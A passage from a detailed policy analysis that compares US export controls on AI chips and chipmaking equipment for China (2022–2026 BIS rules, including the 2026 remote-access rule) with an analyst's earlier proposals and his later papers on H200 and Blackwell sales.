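| Tools for advanced Chinese factories | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial | Very close |
| Limit for logic chips | 28 or 16 nm in the 2021 brief | 16/14 nm | Very close |
| Foreign-owned factories in China | Possible exemption for existing ones, restrictions on new ones | Case-by-case review of both | Partly alike |
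| Supercomputers | No chips for supercomputing organisations | Licences for chips going into large supercomputers, plus limits on named organisations | Close |
| Servicing and know-how | Strict control of technical data | Licences for support by US persons | Same aim, different method |
| Chips made abroad | Foreign direct product rule, used sparingly | Three versions of that rule | Same tool, wider use |
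| AI chips for civilian buyers | Monitor sales and restrict particular users | Presumption of denial for all of China | Opposed |
| Order of controls | Tools first, then chips | Both in the same month | Different |
| Allies | Act together or not at all | United States first | Opposed |
| Cloud computing | Vet large customers | No control | Absent |

The rule most closely resembles Khan's proposals in its factory controls. His option 1B, a plan for controlling tools other than lithography if the Dutch refused to help, covered machines that factories use for both old and new nodes. Officials could refuse a licence if the machine was going to a factory at 16 nm or below and grant it for an older one. Khan thought Chinese companies were unlikely to move machines secretly between factories, because the machines fill rooms, break easily and usually need the manufacturer's staff to install them.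 As a safeguard, officials could also refuse licences to any company that owned an advanced factory until it sold the factory. BIS adopted the same kind of factory-by-factory test, but without this safeguard.

The rule and Khan's proposals differed more in their choice of machines. The new BIS category included machines for depositing metal, which were not among Khan's main candidates under option 1B. The factory control covered American machines of both kinds if they were bound for an advanced factory. But it left out the Dutch and Japanese immersion lithography machines that Khan most wanted to restrict, unless they were under US jurisdiction or an American helped to supply or service them. Khan's four possible thresholds also had no separate limits for memory chips, while BIS set such limits in layers and half-pitch.

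BIS treated existing foreign-owned factories more strictly than Khan had proposed, and new ones possibly more leniently. Khan had warned that even a policy of approving most licences could drive away customers, who would fear delays and refusals. Estevez said BIS had been working with the foreign owners and that the rule had not surprised them.

Khan and BIS both wanted to stop foreign engineers from keeping China's advanced factories running. Khan proposed controlling the technical information needed for repairs. BIS restricted the engineers themselves, so its rule covered an American servicing a Japanese machine. Khan also wanted lighter treatment for "deemed exports", which occur when controlled technology is shared with a foreign national inside the United States, so that American companies could keep hiring foreign engineers. BIS similarly exempted deemed exports from its main new licence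 requirement for advanced chips and the listed machines.

### Civilian buyers and the order of the controls

In its notes to the new category, BIS named the same general types of AI chip that Khan had wanted governments to monitor. But it required a licence for every buyer in China instead of monitoring the chips.

CSIS attributes this to earlier failures to keep chips away from the military while selling to everyone else. After the United States stopped Intel from supplying the National University of Defense Technology in 2015, the university obtained Intel chips through shell companies and used them to build new supercomputers. Khan had blamed the same ban for pushing supercomputing centres towards Chinese chips, and both could have happened at different centres. But the account of shell companies weakens the case for Khan's proposal, which relied on officials to separate dangerous buyers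 from ordinary ones. A rule covering the whole country removes the need to do that inside China, but sellers lose ordinary customers and smugglers can still bring chips in.

Critics of the September letters objected, much as Khan had, that a chip ban would send Chinese buyers to Chinese suppliers. CSIS thought this reasoning was sound if the government did nothing else. In its view, the October rule addressed this objection by also stopping Chinese designers from having their chips made in advanced factories abroad and stopping Chinese factories from buying the tools to make those chips instead.

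Khan had proposed waiting to restrict chips until equipment controls were working. The rule's equipment controls officially took effect two weeks before its chip controls, which was far too short a time to learn whether they worked. For Nvidia, the chip restrictions had come first, by letter. No Chinese factory could match TSMC in 2022, so a defender of the rule could say that Khan's condition was already met for the best chips. But a ban could still give Chinese companies the customers they needed to catch up, which was Khan's concern.

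### Acting before the allies

Khan had recommended controls only if the producing countries acted jointly. He cited analyses suggesting that if the United States imposed broad controls alone, its chip industry would decline.

Estevez told CNAS that the government had gone ahead because national security required it. He said the allies had known what was coming and the United States expected them to follow. American companies would not lose sales of the listed machines to foreign rivals in the meantime, because no foreign company made them. Companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron might develop their own versions, but he expected a deal before that happened.

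This defence partly satisfies Khan's test. If only American companies make a machine, a US control covers every producer. But BIS also stopped American companies from supplying advanced Chinese factories with other machines, some of which had Japanese or European competitors. For those, the United States was taking the risk Khan had warned about, and Estevez was relying on a deal that did not yet exist.

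American, Japanese and Dutch officials reached an understanding in Washington in January 2023, but the governments did not publish its terms. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment that July, and the Netherlands did the same for some of ASML's immersion lithography machines in September. The United States therefore got help from the two countries Khan considered most important, including on some of the machines he most wanted to control, but American companies had to wait most of a year for it.

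By acting first, the United States may have helped persuade its allies. Khan had recommended restricting American equipment for that reason, to put more "skin in the game". But he meant this as part of a joint effort, and the later agreement does not show that the United States needed to act alone to secure it.

### Why likeness does not prove authorship

Several of the similarities have other explanations. Below about 16 nm, chipmakers need different machines to build non-planar transistors, so an engineer seeking a clear limit might well have chosen that point without reading Khan. American, South Korean and Taiwanese companies had advanced factories in China, which gave officials a diplomatic reason to treat foreign owners differently. The foreign direct product rule had already worked against Huawei.

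Khan's brief offered eight options, four thresholds and several fallback plans, so almost any serious rule on chips would have matched it somewhere. The factory-by-factory test at 16 nm is better evidence of influence than the general idea of restricting chipmaking tools, because it is more specific. But the brief was public, and several of Khan's former CSET colleagues were working on the policy with him, so someone else could have brought the test into the rule.

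Many other people contributed to the rule's text. ArentFox Schiff's *US Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing* (2022), a law firm's note to clients, called the BIS Regulatory Policy team "the people who write the BIS regulations" and said the rule explained why they had been so hard to reach for two weeks. A committee of several departments also had to approve the changes for the 28 listed organisations.

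The differences do not rule Khan out either. He may have changed his mind after 2021, or argued for narrower chip controls and lost. On civilian chip sales, his published view was in some ways closer to the Treasury's position in the internal debate than to the policy the NSC secured. Nobody can tell which side he took from the rule alone, without drafts, memos or an account from someone in the meetings.

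In October 2022, Estevez used the phrase "skin in the game" to explain why the United States had restricted its own companies first. Khan's 2021 brief had used the same phrase, but Estevez said he had been hearing it from the allies, so the shared wording does not show that the brief influenced him.

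## The October 2023 updates and what Khan has argued since

BIS replaced much of the 2022 rule on October 17, 2023, with one rule on chips and another on chipmaking equipment. Most of the changes took effect a month later. The equipment rule closed a gap in the lithography controls that Khan had pointed out in 2020. The chip rule moved further from his 2021 proposals, but his views have since shifted in the same direction. In two papers in late 2025, he argued against selling China even AI chips a step below Nvidia's best. It is not known whether he was still at the NSC when BIS wrote the 2023 rules.

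### A new measure of chip power

The A800 had exposed the weakness of the data-transfer test. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in the new chip rule that some chips below the 2022 limits were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications". It told one commenter that it was keeping the transfer test, but the new limits use two other measures instead.

Total processing performance is much like the 2022 processing score. Companies had complained that BIS never defined an "operation", so BIS worked out a stricter method of calculation with its technical advisers. Performance density is total processing performance divided by the area in square millimetres of the processor die, the piece of silicon that does the calculating. It covers small chips that are modest individually but that a buyer could install in large numbers.

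A data-centre chip needs a licence if it has any of the following:

- total processing performance of at least 4,800
- total processing performance of at least 2,400 and performance density of at least 1.6
- total processing performance of at least 1,600 and performance density of at least 3.2

Chips that companies do not design or market for data centres, such as gaming chips, need one only at 4,800 or above.

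The A800 still scored 4,992, on a die of 826 square millimetres, which gives its performance density:

4,992 ÷ 826 = 6.04

The chip was over the 4,800 limit, and its slower connections no longer helped. Nvidia's next data-centre chip for China, the H20, performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second on a die of 814 square millimetres:

296 × 8 = 2,368

2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.91

The H20 was 32 points below the 2,400 limit, and its density was too low for the 1,600 limit to apply. Nvidia could hardly have offered more performance on a die that size without reaching a limit.

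Neither measure counts memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip moves data to and from its memory. Bandwidth matters most when a company runs a finished AI model instead of training one. With the H20, Nvidia again took advantage of a feature that BIS did not measure. Adamson, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?*, rated the H20 "best in class" for running models at scale.

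### More countries, and the buyer's parent company

The 2022 chip controls applied to China, and BIS added Macau in January 2023. The new chip rule extended them to dozens of other countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, because BIS feared that buyers there would pass chips on. BIS expected to approve most license applications for these countries, but it kept the presumption of denial for countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

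BIS also began to consider who owned the buyer. A company based in China, or with its ultimate parent there, now needed a licence wherever it took delivery. A Chinese company could no longer avoid the controls by buying through a subsidiary in Singapore. Despite later changes in policy, BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this test still applied worldwide, according to a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

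All this was broader than Khan's 2021 plan to monitor AI chip sales and cut off particular users, but one new exception resembled that plan. For weaker data-centre chips and the strongest gaming chips, a seller could notify BIS before the first shipment to China and wait 25 days while officials considered the risk. The seller needed a written purchase order and could not supply military users. Khan, by contrast, had wanted quarterly sales reports, which would have let officials act only after the chips were sold.

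A commenter told BIS that revenue from China pays for American research, an argument Khan had made earlier. BIS did not dispute this and agreed that the trade was important, but it replied that China's mixing of military and civilian industry made it much harder to tell which sales were purely civilian.

### Lithography

Khan had shown in 2020 that the American rule missed the best argon fluoride immersion machines because of a factor of 0.35 in its formula, which put them at about 50 nm when the limit was 45 nm. In *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), its new equipment rule, BIS changed the factor to 0.25:

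193 × 0.25 ÷ 1.35 = about 36 nm

The machines were now within the limit, but most of them come from the Netherlands. The United States can normally control a foreign-made machine under the de minimis rule only if it has enough American content. BIS set that threshold at zero for one group of immersion machines, so a single American part was enough. These machines were slightly less precise than the ones the Dutch had started requiring export licenses for that September. The zero threshold applied only to machines bound for advanced factories, and only if the exporting country did not control them itself.

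This brought BIS much closer to Khan on which machines to control. Its method was further from his, because he had wanted the Dutch to agree and had treated pressure on allies as a fallback. BIS presented the new equipment controls as anticipating adoption by the Wassenaar Arrangement, which Khan had expected to be slow.

BIS also made smaller changes. It added more types of machine and extended the controls to other arms-embargoed countries, but relaxed the limits on Americans who worked for companies based in the United States or closely allied countries. When a commenter complained that the 2022 rule had helped Chinese suppliers of materials, BIS replied that its lists were meant for "key gateway items" that China needed and did not make, which was much the same test Khan had proposed.

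### Cloud access

In 2023 BIS only asked for comments on the risks of cloud providers, as Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) noted. BIS had decided in 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not import a chip could therefore rent one in a third country.

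BIS acted on this three years later. It filed *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on November 16, and the rule took effect on November 19. The rule controls the chips that provide cloud services rather than redefining those services as exports. Exporters of advanced chips need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to supply a "significant" amount of computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. A data centre that already has the chips needs a licence before it starts to serve such a customer on that scale. Centres that were doing so before the rule have 90 days to get a licence.

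Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined total processing performance of 12 million, counted across data centres that operate as one. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 H100s reach the threshold. BIS exempted the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, and said it would judge applications case by case. It also began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a high risk of diversion. Sales to American-owned buyers in these countries are exempt if the seller meets reporting requirements.

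The BIS rule applies the same principle as Khan's option 8, that a customer who would need a licence to import the chips should also need one to rent them. Khan had not known which law to use. His example was a shell company renting from a provider inside the United States, while BIS describes its rule as aimed at data centres overseas.

BIS was unusually open about who wrote its remote access rule. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the NSC. In 2022, the Treasury had been the department most opposed to chip controls.

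### Khan's forecasts and what happened

Khan expected equipment controls to freeze or perhaps shrink China's advanced chipmaking capacity, but SMIC makes chips at 7 nm and is expanding. In *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Institute for Progress, 2025), Khan and his co-authors cited a forecast from the research firm SemiAnalysis that SMIC's output of processor dies for Huawei's Ascend AI chips would grow about 2.75 times between the first and last quarters of 2026.

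China also kept buying foreign chipmaking tools, and Chinese companies used state subsidies to stockpile them. Adamson and colleagues noted that several American and allied toolmakers earned well over 40% of their revenue in China in 2024. Khan had estimated how much revenue toolmakers would lose there, and had expected them to recover as companies built factories elsewhere.

Khan's forecasts assumed stricter controls than the allies adopted. He had wanted every country that makes chipmaking equipment to refuse sales to advanced Chinese factories, but in October 2025 ASML could still sell most Chinese buyers immersion machines such as the NXT:1980, which can make 7 nm chips. The outcome therefore doesn't show what the controls he wanted would have achieved. But his plan depended on the allies' agreement, and he had underestimated how much China could do with the machines it already had or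 could still buy.

He was more accurate about how hard the machines would be to copy. In 2025, Chinese companies had no share of the immersion lithography market and were testing a prototype for 28 nm chips. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine, which had not yet made working chips. Khan had expected a commercial one to take at least a decade from 2021, so it is too early to judge that forecast.

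China has also struggled to make AI chips in quantity. Adamson and colleagues estimated that the United States and its partners had 35 to 38 times China's capacity to make chips at 7 nm and below in 2025, adjusted for quality. Reportedly, only 5% to 20% of Huawei's AI dies worked, compared with perhaps 60% to 80% of Nvidia's newest. Memory was even scarcer. Every leading AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory beside the processor, and China made almost none in 2025. The HBM it is expected to make in 2026 would be enough for about 275,000 of Huawei's best chips, which together have the processing power of 55,000 of Nvidia's flagship B300s.

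Forecasts of Huawei's total output for 2026 ranged from 62,000 to 160,000 B300 equivalents, or 1% to 2% of American output. SemiAnalysis expected output to fall from 146,000 in 2025, while Bloomberg expected it to rise from 95,000. These forecasts rest mostly on models of factory capacity. Every Huawei AI chip that analysts are known to have taken apart contained processor dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. By the end of 2024, Huawei had illicitly obtained 2.9 million dies from TSMC, enough for 290,000 B300 equivalents, which is more than any of these estimates of its annual output.

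Khan helped design the policy, so he is not a neutral judge of it, but he and his co-authors took these figures from analysts, news reports and the Commerce Department. An outside estimate also shows a large American lead. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, from April 2026, estimated that the United States had 9 to 12 times as much computing power as China.

Khan was too optimistic in thinking that China was unlikely to retaliate drastically. China restricted exports of gallium in 2023 and of several rare earths in 2025. In October 2025, he published a proposal at IFP for an emergency programme to secure American supplies of rare earths.

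### His papers on Blackwell and Hopper chips

In 2025 the second Trump administration began requiring licences to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China, then in July allowed sales in return for 15% of the revenue, according to the Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership*. In August President Trump suggested that he might also allow a weakened version of Nvidia's newest generation, Blackwell. News reports described a chip, the B30A, with half the B300's performance at half the price.

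Adamson and colleagues argued that halving the chip would make little difference because companies train AI models on thousands of linked chips, so a Chinese laboratory could buy twice as many. They estimated that a training cluster of B30As would cost about 20% more than an equally powerful one built with B300s. The B30A would score about 30,000, more than 12 times as much as the H20.

They then estimated who would get the computing power made in 2026. They assumed that American companies would make 6.89 million B300 equivalents, with three quarters going to American buyers, and that Chinese companies would make 167,000. Without exports or smuggling, the American advantage would be:

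6.89 million × 0.75 ÷ 167,000 = about 31

| Scenario for 2026 | American advantage over China |
|---|---|
| No exports or smuggling | 31 times |
| No exports, 4% of American output smuggled | 11.7 to 11.2 times |
| China buys 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 4.0 to 3.3 times |
| China buys 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 2.4 to 1.7 times |
| The whole American industry sells heavily to China | From 1.6 times to a Chinese lead of 1.1 times |

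The better figure in each range assumes that chipmakers can expand production to meet Chinese demand. If they can't, each chip sold to China leaves one fewer for other buyers. The table also strongly supports better enforcement, since smuggling alone removes more than half of the advantage.

The administration decided in November not to allow the B30A and turned to the H200, the best of Nvidia's previous generation, Hopper. Khan was the first-named author of the December 7 paper on whether to export the H200. He and his colleagues found that it had about 32% more processing power than Huawei's best chip, and that Huawei had no plans to match it before the end of 2027. Chinese companies would pay about 50% more than American companies for equally powerful training clusters. Without exports or smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much new computing power as China in 2026.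 Unlimited H200 sales would cut that to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The results vary with Chinese demand and with how far American companies adopt 4-bit calculations, which Blackwell chips can perform and Hopper chips cannot.

Khan had argued almost the opposite in 2021, when he warned that a broad ban would send Chinese customers to Chinese chipmakers and deprive American companies of money for research. In 2025 he and his co-authors rejected the first of these claims in the case of AI chips. Huawei could not make enough chips to fill the gap, they wrote, and Beijing would reserve some customers for it whatever the United States did. American chips would therefore add to China's supply without displacing many Chinese ones.

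The two positions are closer than they look. In 2021 Khan defended chip sales in general, but he had already singled out AI chips for monitoring. He had also said that governments could restrict chips once China was unable to make its own, and he now believed China was unable to make its own AI chips. When factories cannot keep up with demand, an American company that loses a Chinese customer can sell to someone else.

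His aim seems to have changed, however. In 2021 he wanted to keep chips from the military and other dangerous users while letting ordinary companies buy them, but in 2025 he wanted to limit China's total computing power, whoever owned it. He also called for a ban on all sales to China of the immersion machines needed for advanced AI chips, whichever factory they were going to. That is closer to his April 2020 proposal than to the factory-by-factory test of 2021.

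Khan is not known to have publicly explained the change. He discussed the Blackwell paper on a CSIS podcast, *What Sales of Nvidia's Blackwell Chip to China Would Mean for the AI Race*, but the published summary does not mention his earlier view. As of July 2026, IFP's list of his work included nothing from that year.

### The case for selling

Supporters of sales now make Khan's 2021 argument. *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, said that exports would take money from Chinese competitors, pay for American research and keep China's leading AI companies reliant on American technology. It also said that a ban would free Chinese chipmakers from their strongest competition. ITIF objected only to the government's 25% fee, which it thought would undermine these benefits. Brookings' *How overly aggressive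 bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) added that a shortage would push China to develop its own chips more effectively. Another Brookings commentary, *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right*, relied on the claim that AI progress had levelled off, which events in 2026 have not supported.

Khan's case is stronger for 2026, because Chinese orders for Huawei chips that year cannot create the HBM needed to make them. Over ten years, however, steady orders could pay for the factories and software that Huawei lacks, and his single-year estimates don't show whether they will. Supporters of sales also face the problem that Beijing may not want to stay dependent on American chips. Its regulators barred companies from buying the H20 in 2025, and the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes a debate in China over whether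 to buy the H200.

Others would allow some sales. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that the number of chips mattered most, and that a few hundred thousand H200s would be very different from several million. AI Frontiers proposed allowing only chips that match what Chinese companies can already buy at home, so that the limit would rise with Chinese technology rather than with American technology.

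### The chip rules in December 2026

Chinese buyers still need a licence for any chip above the 2023 limits, but the presumption of denial no longer covers all such chips. Trump approved H200 sales the day after Khan's December 2025 paper came out, with 25% of the revenue going to the United States. Since January 2026, BIS has considered applications case by case for chips up to the level of the H200 and AMD's MI325X. Under the conditions in the Federal Register (2026), a company's shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it ships for use in the United States, an outside laboratory must test every shipment, and the buyer must screen remote users. Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the policy could allow up to a million chips. More powerful chips, including the B300, still face a presumption of denial. The parent-company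 test applies worldwide. Since November 19, overseas data centres have also needed licences to rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies.
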